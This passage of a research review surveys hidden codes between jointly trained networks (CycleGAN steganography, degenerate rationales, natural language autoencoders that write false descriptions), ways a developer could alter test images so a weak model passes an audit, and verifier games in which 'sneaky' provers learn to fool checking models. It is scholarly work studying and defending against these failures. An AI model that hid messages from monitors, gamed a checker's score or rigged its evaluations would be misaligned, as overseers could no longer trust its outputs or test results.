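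An insider is a more plausible source of such images, because a developer has the weights, has a reason to want a good score, and sometimes also runs the test. But a developer who can get the test images in advance can cheat more easily by training the model on them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) shows that a model's owner who knows some of the audit data can train a model that does well in the audit and badly on real data. One of its examples is an insurer that uses an inaccurate model to deny claims.

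Altering the test images leaves the model and its training data unchanged, so someone who inspects only those will find no trace of the cheating.

### Without the model's weights

A false friend who can't get the model's weights could design the changes on another network and hope that they transfer. Tao and colleagues leave open whether they would, and there still seem to be no direct tests.

The closest later evidence comes from methods that, like Moon and colleagues', protect images against attack before the owner uploads them. In *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) designed changes on one adversarially trained network, using labels predicted by a separate, more accurate classifier. They then tested the changed images on 11 other networks and reported a 3.7% improvement in accuracy on unattacked images.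 That figure may partly be a comparison with earlier defences, so it doesn't show how many errors the changes corrected.

Wang and colleagues combine two kinds of step. A forward step lowers the loss directly, as Tao and colleagues' method does. A backward step computes an attack, then moves the image the same distance in the opposite direction. Both steps give the same result in the logistic example. In deep networks, they found that forward steps fit the network used to design them too closely, while backward steps transferred better to other networks. A false friend without access to the model's weights might therefore have to use a different method from the one that produced the 100% scores above.

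They also say that their method does not work for models with no resistance to attack, which include the useless networks in Tao and colleagues' first experiment. Transfer to those networks would be surprising anyway. Two networks can share a pattern for "cat" if both have learned something about cats, but there is no reason to expect a network trained on random labels to respond to the same pattern as any other. If helpful changes transfer between models at all, they will probably hide the errors of a mediocre model more easily than those of a useless one.

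Someone altering test images to help a poor model pass might do best to design the changes on an adversarially trained network. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, compared 36 image models and found that attacks designed on adversarially trained models transferred better to other models than attacks designed on ordinary ones. Nobody knows yet whether helpful changes also transfer better when designed on adversarially trained models.

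Some changes protect images from attacks on many models without hiding the models' errors. In *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, Liang and Pun (2026) sharpen the image, which requires no label or model. Sharpening reduced the success of transferred attacks by 12.7% on average and had a negligible effect on accuracy when there was no attack. Signs of image processing are therefore not necessarily evidence of cheating.

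### Protecting the test

Keeping the test images secret is the most direct protection, because someone who wants a poor model to pass can't alter files they can't reach. It also stops a developer from training on the images. But it only works if the images were unaltered when the tester collected them.

Test images from the internet carry different risks depending on their age. If an image was posted before the model existed, nobody can have tailored it to that model, but the developer may have trained on it. An image made after training can't be in the training data, but somebody with the model's weights may have altered it before posting it. A tester can avoid both problems by taking new photographs and keeping them private, unless someone has tampered with the objects photographed.

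If the test set has to be public, its publisher can release a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if even one pixel does. Anyone can then check that their copy matches the original. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the evaluation on trusted hardware, so that outsiders can verify the result without seeing a private model or data, though they must still trust the company that provides the hardware. Neither measure helps if someone altered the images before they were hashed or loaded onto the hardware.

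Undoing the changes is less reliable. Wang and colleagues found that JPEG compression distorted their prepared images but did not cancel the protection. They also applied their own method a second time and subtracted the change it made, but even with the same network and settings, the images remained 2.2% more resistant to attack than unprepared ones.

A tester could also attack the test images before giving them to the model, a check that Tao and colleagues discuss. In the logistic example, the attack exactly cancels the false friend's help if the tester knows the false friend's budget, but it may not in a deep network. They leave open whether a false friend could prepare images that a bad model still gets right under attack. Moon and colleagues' prepared photographs resisted many attacks, which suggests that this is possible. The check would also unfairly penalize an ordinary network tested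 on images that no false friend had altered, since its accuracy under attack is close to zero.

A small set of new photographs is enough to show that a perfect score is misleading. The ordinary network in the table above is right 94.38% of the time, so the chance that it gets 100 new images all right is 0.9438 to the power of 100, or about 0.3%. For the network trained on wrong labels, two or three new images would usually be enough to reveal a mistake.

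A smaller drop in accuracy on new photographs may only mean that they are harder than the old ones. The tester can check this by running both sets through a second model that someone altering the images would have had no reason to target. If both models' accuracy falls by about the same amount, the new photographs are probably harder. If only the first model does worse, someone may have altered the old test images, or the developer may have trained on them.

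## Networks trained together that hide the answer in their signals

A false friend deliberately tries to raise a model's score. Two networks can produce a similarly misleading result without anyone intending it if a developer trains them together and rewards them only for their joint success. During training, one network, the helper, learns to produce friendly inputs for the other, the receiver. The receiver's weights change too, so it can learn to respond to signals that would be useless to another model.

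### Photographic detail hidden in a map

CycleGAN is a method for turning one kind of image into another without matched training pairs. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and a second network, G, turns a map y into a photograph.

The training has two goals. F and G must produce images that two further networks, called discriminators, can't tell from real ones. They must also keep the round-trip loss low:

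‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

The first term measures how much a photograph changes when F turns it into a map and G turns it back. The second does the same for maps. Without this loss, F could draw any realistic map, whatever the photograph showed. The loss is meant to make F keep the round trip accurate by drawing what is in the photograph.

But a map leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Suppose that half of the roofs that look grey on the map have a black dot in the photograph, and that the dot's pixel has the value 1 if the dot is there and 0 if it isn't. If F draws both kinds of roof in the same grey, G can't tell them apart, and any value it outputs between 0 and 1 has an average error of 0.5. If F makes the grey slightly lighter when there is a dot, and G learns what the lighter grey means, the error falls to 0. The round-trip loss therefore rewards a hidden code, and the discriminator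 doesn't penalize it as long as the difference in grey is too small to detect.

Chu and colleagues found such a code. One of their test photographs had a pattern of black dots on a white roof. F's map showed the roof as solid grey, yet G put the dots back precisely. They saw the same thing with nearly every aerial photograph and with other sets of images.

Several tests exposed the signal:

- **More contrast.** They strengthened the contrast around each pixel of the map. Areas that had looked blank turned out to contain a fine pattern, which a real map didn't have.
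- **Noise.** They added random noise to the maps of 50 photographs. Noise of only three brightness levels out of 256 changed G's photographs almost as much as any stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG also ruined the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, had little effect, so G must have taken most of the detail from the fine pattern and not from the visible map.
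- **Extra trees.** They edited a tree into a photograph in two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees. On a different map, the same change didn't always produce a tree, so the code depends partly on the rest of the picture.

### A receiver that becomes easier to steer

Chu and colleagues then showed that anyone with G's weights could create these hidden signals. They started from an unrelated map and adjusted it by gradient descent until G produced a target photograph they had chosen. A faint change to almost any map was enough. This is an adversarial attack, and its objective has nearly the same form as the round-trip loss, so they describe CycleGAN's training as a continual attack on G in which F learns to generate the adversarial maps.

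F's maps are friendly inputs for the round trip. F alters them within the discriminator's limits, which lowers G's error on the right photograph. The helpers in earlier sections mostly worked with a fixed model and could use only the sensitivities it already had, but here G changes too. As training went on, smaller changes were enough to make G produce a target photograph. Chu and colleagues interpret this as G cooperating by becoming more susceptible. That susceptibility also lets an outsider steer G just as easily.

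Chu and colleagues propose giving the map a fourth channel, alongside its three colours, to hold the details that F would otherwise hide. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (2019) instead adds noise about as strong as the hidden signal to the translated image before the second network turns it back, so that the networks can't rely on that signal.

Noise reduces how much information the channel can carry, but not to zero. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, a signal as strong as the noise can still carry up to half a bit per pixel value, which adds up over thousands of values. To use this capacity, F would have to spread each detail over many pixels, as a radio transmitter's error-correcting code spreads a message over many symbols.

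### Explanations made of punctuation

A hidden code does more harm when people rely on the signal as an explanation. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, designed a text model that has to justify its answers. A selector reads a whole beer review and keeps a few words. A predictor sees only those words and estimates the reviewer's rating of, for example, the beer's appearance. The words serve as the explanation. Nobody tells the selector which words to keep, and both networks train together to minimise

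(prediction − rating)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between kept and dropped words).

The two penalties, with weights λ₁ and λ₂, encourage short, unbroken phrases. The gradient can't pass through the selection because each word is either selected or not, so the program tries several selections and makes those with lower loss more likely.

The explanations looked good when checked against about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked which sentences discussed which aspect of the beer. Of the words that the selector kept for appearance, 96.3% came from sentences marked as discussing it, compared with 80.6% for a model that picks words by attention weights. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) still calls the selector-based design the standard framework.

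Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, describe a failure that they call degeneration, in which the selector signals the class through its choice of words, whatever the words mean. Take two short reviews, one positive and one negative:

| Review | Class | Selector keeps | Predictor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huge head, thick lacing. | Positive | , | Positive |
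| Cloudy, no lacing. | Negative | . | Negative |

The selector processes the whole review, so it can determine the class and keep a comma for "positive" or a full stop for "negative". The predictor learns which class each mark represents. If the selector classifies every review correctly, accuracy is perfect, but the kept mark doesn't explain the class, because reviews of both classes contain both marks. Yu and colleagues mention the same code with the marks reversed.

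The penalties meant to make explanations readable are lower for this code. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁, so the penalty is 5λ₁ for keeping the comma (one word and two switches) and 6λ₁ for keeping "thick lacing" (two words and two switches). Keeping the final full stop needs only one switch, so its penalty is 3λ₁.

Removing punctuation wouldn't solve the problem, because the selector could keep the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The reviews average 145 words, so choosing one word can convey about seven bits, and identifying the class takes only one.

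A code like this could start by chance. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) describes how a selector sometimes picks meaningless words and the predictor is right anyway, so training treats those words as support for the answer. The paper aims to show that such problems are worse with pre-trained language models. This is plausible, since a selector must be able to work out the class before it can encode it.

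There is some evidence that Lei and colleagues' original method hides the answer in the words it selects. When Yu and colleagues trained it on passages about appearance, it tended to keep colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most of these passages start with the colour, so the selector may have been using some colours to signal "positive" and others to signal "negative". Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model that read every word. But the colour of a beer may also affect its rating. Lei and colleagues' precision test couldn't distinguish these explanations, because a colour word comes from the right sentence in either case.

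### A second predictor for the words left out

Yu and colleagues made two changes. In the first, a classifier reads the whole review and gives its predicted class to the selector. This should improve accuracy, but it also makes a code easier to form, since the selector only has to pass the class on.

The second change added another predictor, which receives only the words that the selector leaves out. The selector is penalized unless this predictor's loss is higher than the main predictor's by a set margin. In the example above, the words left out include "thick lacing", so the second predictor also gets the answer right and the selector is penalized. To avoid the penalty, the selector has to keep the words that reveal the class.

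The table shows the results on full reviews, where the selector kept 10% of the words, and on passages about appearance only, where it kept about eight words. A model that read all the words scored 87.6% on the full reviews and 87.1% on the appearance passages.

| Method | Full reviews: accuracy | Full reviews: precision of kept words | Appearance only: accuracy | Appearance only: accuracy from words left out |
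|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' method | 82.1% | 86.1% | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| With second predictor | 83.5% | 86.5% | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Selector given the predicted class | 87.1% | 68.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| With second predictor | 86.2% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The third row shows the outward signs of a code between the selector and the predictor. The predictor did almost as well as a model that read everything, but so did a second predictor that saw only the words the selector left out, which means the selector had left out most of the evidence. The remedy reduced the second predictor's accuracy to 73.6% and lowered the first's by less than two points.

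However, 73.6% is far above the 50% expected from guessing, and adding the second predictor to Lei and colleagues' original method made little difference. Yu and colleagues prove that a selection meeting all their requirements minimises the selector's loss, but training may not find it. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) cites later work arguing that some published remedies aren't guaranteed to prevent degeneration.

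### Testing an explanation on a reader who doesn't know the code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found the same failure in images. They used L2X to train a selector and a predictor together on MNIST digits, and let the selector keep only one pixel of each image. The predictor named 96.0% of the digits correctly. The pixel's position can be enough to identify the digit, because choosing one of 784 pixels can convey up to 9.6 bits and naming a digit takes 3.3.

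To detect such codes, they train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images in which a coin toss decides whether to keep each pixel. The tosses are independent of the image, so the choice of pixels carries no information about the digit. They then give the evaluator the pixels that the selector chose. In the punctuation example, the evaluator would have been trained on lone commas from both positive and negative reviews, so its accuracy would be about 50% instead of 100%. An evaluator trained on the selector's own choices would learn the code, which is a weakness of an earlier test called ROAR.

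Jethani and colleagues also used the coin tosses to train a predictor, in a method called REAL-X. The selector learns from this predictor's outputs, but the predictor never trains on the selector's choices, so it can't learn a code from them. The table compares REAL-X with L2X and INVASE, another method that trains both networks together.

| Method | Accuracy on digits, own predictor | Accuracy on digits, EVAL-X |
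|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The 11.4% may understate how much a single pixel reveals, because coin tosses leave the evaluator with about half the pixels of each training image and almost never just one. The comparison also favours REAL-X, because its predictor and the evaluator were trained the same way.

Two radiologists provided a more independent test. They ranked four methods' explanations for 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected areas were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the three jointly trained methods had average ranks between 2.29 and 3.57.

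A selection can also hide one important feature while showing other important ones. In Jethani and colleagues' example, a model predicts the risk of death for patients with chest pain. If a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is most informative, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be. The selector can read the troponin value and keep only the appropriate image. The predictor can then infer the blood result from which image it gets, so the explanation leaves out troponin even though it affects every prediction. In artificial data with such a feature, the jointly trained methods included it in only 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always did.

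### When hidden codes arise

In both CycleGAN and the selectors, the sender and receiver train together, their channel has more capacity than the intended message needs, and the reward depends only on whether they succeed. Each remedy weakens one of these conditions. REAL-X stops the receiver from adapting to the sender, noise reduces the capacity, and Yu and colleagues' second predictor changes the reward.

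Label leakage doesn't require joint training, as Tao and colleagues showed with untrained networks. But there is no reason to expect an ordinary review classifier to treat a lone comma as praise, because the comma gets that meaning from joint training.

Limiting the signal's capacity can work for CycleGAN, because a photograph contains a lot of detail, but it is much less useful for explanations. A review's class takes only one bit, so any explanation long enough to be informative also has room to encode it. The remaining options are to change the training or the reward. The Merlin–Arthur classifiers in the next section change both by adding a sender that tries to mislead the receiver.

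These conditions make a code possible but not certain. Yu and colleagues tested Lei and colleagues' method on the original task, predicting a numerical rating, and 90.1% of the words it kept came from the right sentences. The figure fell to 86.1% when the task had only two classes. They suggest that numerical ratings give the selector more detailed feedback, which makes arbitrary codes less likely.

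### A round trip through English

A recent method for explaining language models meets all three conditions. As a language model processes text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers called an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one network to describe an activation in English and another to recover the activation from the description. As with CycleGAN, the reward depends on how closely the round trip's result matches the original.

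Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related to the activation's content. To keep it readable, they first train both networks on summaries written by the language model Claude, and they add a penalty of a kind normally used to limit how far a network drifts from its starting point. The descriptions became more informative during training but also contained false claims.

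An Alignment Forum post, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, tests how much the round trip depends on true descriptions. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. One pair of networks started from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false, and another started from honest descriptions. After joint training, the first pair recovered 68% of the variation in the activations and the honest pair recovered 70%. But when a Claude model checked the first pair's claims against the original text, it rated only 0.7% of them as plausible. For the honest pair, that figure fell from 21% to 7.6% during joint training.

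Much of the useful information may be stated openly in the descriptions, among false statements that the second network does not use. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it made up the rest. A pair trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which concerns that word, recovered 67%. The false claims could instead work as a code, but that explanation is more complicated.

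In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) measured whether the descriptions are useful beyond helping the second network. They trained pairs on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds. Scores on every test improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstruction reward kept rising, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying when a book was written or how the model had solved a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful to the second network may be displacing details useful to people. They also note that a description could satisfy the objective by repeating the original text word for word.

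They then changed the reward for a final 50 rounds, using a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. The claims became substantially more accurate, and the only meaningful loss was in detecting concepts that they had inserted into the model. When they used this reward from the beginning, the descriptions became vague and hedged, presumably because a vague claim is less likely to be false.

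The descriptions do carry information that a model outside the pair can use. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language or age group, or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, it did better when given the descriptions than the text itself. But both networks in the pair started as copies of Qwen3-8B, so a model from a different family would be a stricter test of whether the meaning is in the English.

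## How a model can use help from a sender it does not trust

Training that makes a model harder to attack usually makes it harder to help as well, and it lowers accuracy. A model that can't identify the sender of its input therefore has to limit every sender's influence, unless honest senders can use some kind of message that hostile ones can't.

### Bandits that react to the player

*Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) uses a gambling game to work out how much a player should let an unknown party influence the result. The game is a two-armed bandit, a machine with two levers that hides a reward behind one of them in each round. The player wins by pulling that lever. Without outside influence, the reward is behind lever 1 in 40% of rounds and behind lever 2 in the other 60%.

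A reactive bandit also knows the player's strategy, meaning the probability of pulling each lever, but not how a particular coin toss will land. It multiplies its usual probability for each lever by

e^(β × the player's probability of pulling that lever)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If β is positive, the bandit moves the reward towards the player's favourite lever, and if β is negative, it moves it away. The size of β sets how far the bandit will depart from its habits.

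Ortega and Legg compared two players who each pull each lever about 500 times in 1,000 rounds. One tosses a coin every round to choose a lever, and the other pulls lever 1 for the first 500 rounds and lever 2 for the rest. The table gives the share of rounds each should win according to the formula, and adds a third player who always pulls lever 2.

| Bandit | β | Coin toss | 500 of each, in order | Always lever 2 |
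|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 1 | 50% | 72% | 80% |
| Indifferent | 0 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Hostile | −1 | 50% | 28% | 36% |
| Very hostile | −2 | 50% | 13% | 17% |

The coin-tosser wins half the rounds against every bandit, because even a bandit that knows the strategy can't predict the next lever. A predictable player does much better with a friendly bandit and much worse with a hostile one. If the player doesn't know whether it faces the friendly bandit or the very hostile one, always pulling lever 2 beats tossing a coin only when the chance of the friendly bandit is above about 52%. If the hostile bandit is the milder one, a 32% chance is enough.

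In a second experiment, the bandit had four levers with varying payoffs. The lever with the highest average payoff also varied least. It was the best choice with an indifferent bandit, while a hostile bandit forced the player to spread its choices over several levers. With a friendly bandit, the player did best by always pulling the same lever, but the more powerful the friend was, the lower that lever's average payoff and the wider its spread. For the bell-shaped payoffs in this experiment, a friend of a given strength raises the average in proportion to the variance, so it can raise the average of a lever with a standard deviation of 2 about four times as much as that of a lever with a standard deviation of 1. A receiver with a reliable helper may do best with an option that would be poor without help, though an enemy could also do the most damage to that option's payoff.

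In the third experiment, a simple linear classifier sorted 25 points whose labels the other party chose. A slightly hostile party changed labels near the classifier's boundary, and a more hostile one flipped nearly all of them. The classifier recovered much of its performance by randomising its boundary slightly. With a friendly party, both sides settled on one sharp boundary. The other party changed labels rather than inputs, though, and Ortega and Legg left open whether friendly examples exist for deep networks and whether anyone can exploit them.

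A player could also try to find out what kind of bandit it faces. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test with three rooms, in which a friend, an enemy or chance places the reward. Ortega and Legg suggest checking whether the reward's location depends on the player's strategy even when the player's actual move is the same. If it does, the bandit must know something about the strategy. But to learn a bandit's attitude from past rounds, the player has to assume that the attitude stays the same, so a sender that helps during the trial period and attacks afterwards would pass as friendly.

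### An attack on agents that cooperate

Methods that help agents cooperate can give attackers a new target. *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI* (Fujimoto and Pedersen, 2021), a preliminary draft, tests this on a trading game. Two agents each receive one of 12 items and can't see the other's. Each says one of 12 words to the other, then privately requests one of the 144 possible trades. Both get a reward of 1 if they both request the swap of the items they hold, and nothing otherwise. The words mean nothing at first, so the agents must develop a shared code during training.

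The agents learned with a method that keeps a public estimate of what each of them holds, based on what both have heard. This estimate helps them coordinate quickly. Fujimoto and Pedersen used full access to the agents' weights to alter it during training with a single gradient step. Its entries lie between 0 and 1, and the attack changed them by up to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

They trained each group five times. Without an attack, the agents almost always found the best joint strategy within about 1,000 episodes. The attacked groups did not settle on it, and even the smallest attack made a statistically significant difference.

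The smallest of these changes is about ten times the 8/255 typical for images. The experiment didn't include random noise of the same size for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from choosing the direction of the change. The attacker also needed access to the agents' internal estimate, which is much more than the ability to send a misleading word.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

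Computer scientists have studied a related problem since the 1980s under the name "interactive proofs". *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes the basic setup, in which a trustworthy verifier with limited computing power questions a much more powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Under reasonable assumptions, the verifier can solve more problems than it could alone, with only a small chance of being misled.

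Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, applied this idea to classifiers that have to show which part of the input they used. Their design has three players:

- **Merlin** selects a few features of the input, such as some pixels, so that the receiver will name the correct class.
- **Morgana** selects features of the same input so that the receiver will name a wrong class.
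- **Arthur**, the receiver, sees only the selected features and doesn't know who selected them. It can name a class or answer "Don't know!"

Completeness is the share of inputs that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's features. Soundness is the share on which Morgana fails to fool Arthur, meaning he either names the correct class or answers "Don't know!" Anyone can measure both on a test set.

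Their example is a set of pictures of boats and islands, all of which contain sea and sky. Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can develop a hidden code like those in the previous section. Merlin shows the sea if the picture has a boat and the sky if it has an island, and Arthur learns that sea means boat and sky means island. The table shows what happens to this code when Morgana joins in.

| Merlin shows | Arthur's answer to sea or sky | Completeness | Soundness |
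|---|---|---|---|
| Sea for boats, sky for islands | "Boat" for sea, "island" for sky | 100% | 0% |
| Sea for boats, sky for islands | "Don't know!" | 0% | 100% |
| The boat or the island itself | "Don't know!" | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, Morgana shows the sky from every boat picture and the sea from every island picture, and Arthur is wrong each time. Training then teaches Arthur not to choose a class when shown sea or sky. Merlin can no longer use the code and has to switch to features that Morgana can't find in pictures of the other class.

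The remedy works because the two senders have different material to choose from. Either can show sea or sky, but neither can show a boat if the picture doesn't contain one. A sender who may add things to the input doesn't have this limit. Anybody can tape the "racer" sticker to a coffee pot, so a receiver trained against both kinds of sender would learn to ignore the sticker. It would also learn to ignore small pixel changes in the logistic example, where each sender can move the score by 1 whatever the label is. This training therefore works better with helpers who select or explain evidence than with helpers who alter the input.

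### How informative the features must be

Wäldchen and colleagues measure a feature by its precision. If Merlin selects a feature from a boat picture, the feature's precision is the share of pictures containing it that show boats. With two equally common classes, a precision of 50% means the feature gives no information about the class, and 100% means it identifies the class with certainty.

Suppose that Morgana searches perfectly, Arthur plays as well as possible, and the cases where Merlin fails or Morgana succeeds make up at most 2% of the data. Then Merlin's features have a precision of 100% on some subset containing at least 98% of the data. A perfect search is feasible for small tables. If a table has 14 columns and each feature consists of seven of them, there are only 3,432 combinations to try.

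For images, Morgana has to be an imperfect network or search program, so the second guarantee allows all three players to make mistakes:

Average precision ≥ 1 − c − r / (1 − c + r/B), where r = κ × s / α

Here c is the share of inputs on which Arthur fails when given Merlin's features, and s is the share on which Morgana fools Arthur. Each is measured on whichever class gives the higher value. B is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller.

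The other two quantities are harder to know. α compares the senders' skill. It looks only at inputs that contain one of the features Merlin uses successfully for the other class, and divides Morgana's success rate on them by Merlin's own. κ measures how unevenly a group of features can be spread, with each feature rare in one class but bunched together in a few inputs of the other. For two equally common classes with c and s both at 5%, the formula gives:

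| κ | α | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information about the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 1 | 0.5 | 85% | 0.40 bits |
| 6 | 1 | 71% | 0.13 bits |

Naming one of two equally common classes takes 1 bit, so the guarantee in the last row is weak, although Arthur does equally well in all three rows.

Wäldchen and colleagues show the effect of κ with 14 pictures. The first class has six pictures with a different fruit in each, plus one picture with six fish. The second has six pictures with a different fish in each, plus one with all six fruits. Merlin shows a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second. This works on 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can fool Arthur only on the other two. Every fruit and every fish appears once in each class, so each has a precision of 50%. κ is 6 here, and the formula guarantees only 36%. Assuming that κ is 1 would give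 a false guarantee of 71%.

Nobody can currently check whether a real dataset has a small κ. κ is at most the number of features in one input, but that number is astronomically large if any set of pixels counts as a feature. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that Merlin would have difficulty finding such an uneven group of features even where one exists. They also point out that the same kind of group would defeat Yu and colleagues' second predictor, the remedy in the previous section that tests the words left out.

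Tests of the formula used pairs of MNIST digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9, and assumed moderate values for κ and α. The guaranteed precision was always below the measured precision, as it should be. It was close when Merlin could show many pixels, but fell sharply when he could show only a few, partly because Arthur then tended to give up on one of the two digits. The proofs also cover only two classes, with one correct class for each input. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) applies the same game to encoded concepts instead of pixels, and keeps the option to reject.

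### Trying to hide discrimination

In a second test, on census data, Wäldchen and colleagues examined whether Merlin and Arthur could cooperate to hide the reason for a decision. They trained Arthur to accept only men, with Merlin sending one column of each person's record, and then penalised Merlin for sending the column for sex.

When training ignored Morgana, a penalty of 3.5 was enough to produce a code in which Merlin sent the education column for men and the working-hours column for women, and Arthur went on discriminating. When soundness had to be at least 90%, Merlin went back to sending the sex column despite the penalty. Raising the penalty to 10 made Merlin hide it again, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, about the same as guessing.

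The researchers had first removed the columns for marital status and relationship, which are closely linked to sex. Otherwise, Merlin could have used them to communicate a person's sex without sending the sex column. Those columns have high precision, so this would not violate the guarantee, and somebody would still have to decide whether a decision based on them is discrimination. An auditor could test a company's hiring system with the auditor's own Morgana, but the result would mean little if the company's Merlin were much better at searching than that Morgana.

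### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used two senders to train language models whose reasoning is easy to check. A sender, called a prover, is a large model from the GPT-4 family that writes solutions to school maths problems. The receiver, called the verifier, is a much smaller model that scores how likely each solution is to be correct.

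Here, completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, for idealised players, the game reaches a stable outcome exactly when both conditions hold, though real language models can only approximate this.

Training goes through several rounds:

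1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions by the original prover and by the provers from all earlier rounds.
2. The prover is told to be either helpful or sneaky. It writes several solutions to each problem, and the verifier scores them.
3. A helpful prover earns a reward for solutions that are correct and score above average. A sneaky prover earns it for solutions that are incorrect and score above average.
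4. Both models return to their starting weights, and the next round begins with the new solutions added to the verifier's training data.

The problems have known answers, so the program can tell which solutions are correct. In one example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the correct answer for his age is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round gets Shawna's age right but then gives five times nine as 36. By the third round, the sneaky prover calculates Shawna's age as three times five and does the rest of the arithmetic correctly, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

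Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people would also find the solutions easier to check. They gave 75 paid reviewers 45 seconds to check each solution, and used nearly 16,000 judgements. Each reviewer saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage of training.

For comparison, OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) also describes a prover trained only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Reviewers made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily trained ones. The helpful prover gained about half as much accuracy. Reviewers judged its solutions faster and more accurately from round to round, and by the end they did as well as they had with the original model's solutions. So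 the game made the model more accurate while leaving its work no harder or easier to check than before training.

The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. Reviewers became worse at judging them over the rounds, but this finding comes from a pilot with ten reviewers, who saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

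The verifier has to be smaller than the prover, but not too small. The game worked when training the verifier had taken between about a sixtieth and a thousandth of the computing power used to train the prover. When it had taken a ten-thousandth, the game's training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause.

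The verifier must also be unable to tell the two provers apart by style. If helpful and sneaky solutions look different, the verifier can score well by recognising which prover wrote them and never learn to check the maths. Early in training, the styles were so distinct that a very small classifier could identify the prover almost perfectly, but by the last round it could do little better than guess. With a different reward, which put being correct (or, for the sneaky prover, incorrect) ahead of convincing the verifier, the styles stayed distinct and the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool.

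### A sender who works for the score

Both provers' rewards depend on the verifier's score, which gives them an incentive to raise that score instead of solving the problem well. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research non-profit FAR AI, describes the general problem. Many plans for making AI safe use one model to check or train another. FAR AI calls the checking model the helper, but in this report's terms it is the receiver. If the trained model's reward is the checking model's score, training also rewards exploiting the checking model's mistakes.

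FAR AI rated the risk by how well the trained model could exploit the checker and how much it would gain by doing so. The risk was high when the checker's score was the reward, and low to medium when the model only imitated examples or the checker only evaluated a finished model. Even when the checker is used only for evaluation, there is some pressure towards models that exploit it if developers use its results to decide which training runs to stop.

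A more capable checker isn't necessarily safe either. FAR AI cites an attack on KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. The attacking program won 97% of its games against KataGo, though it was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Kirchner and colleagues tested a prover that was rewarded only for the verifier's score. In each round, they trained it until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, which shows that a prover can learn to score well without solving the problem. They then added its solutions to the verifier's training data and started again. The verifiers generally took longer to fool in later rounds, and eventually some were not fooled within the full 8,000 training steps. Reviewers did not become significantly better at judging the solutions, but this result also comes from the flawed pilot.

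The two-prover game reduces the problem by making the reward depend on the correct answer as well as the verifier's score. A helpful prover gains nothing from a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover finds such solutions for the verifier to learn from. After the first round of training, none of the three attacks that Kirchner and colleagues tried could fool a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 steps. Two of the attacks could still fool a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until the fourth round. They acknowledge having no simple way to test a verifier against every possible sneaky prover, and an attacker with more time might succeed where theirs failed.

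### Separating the answer from the explanation

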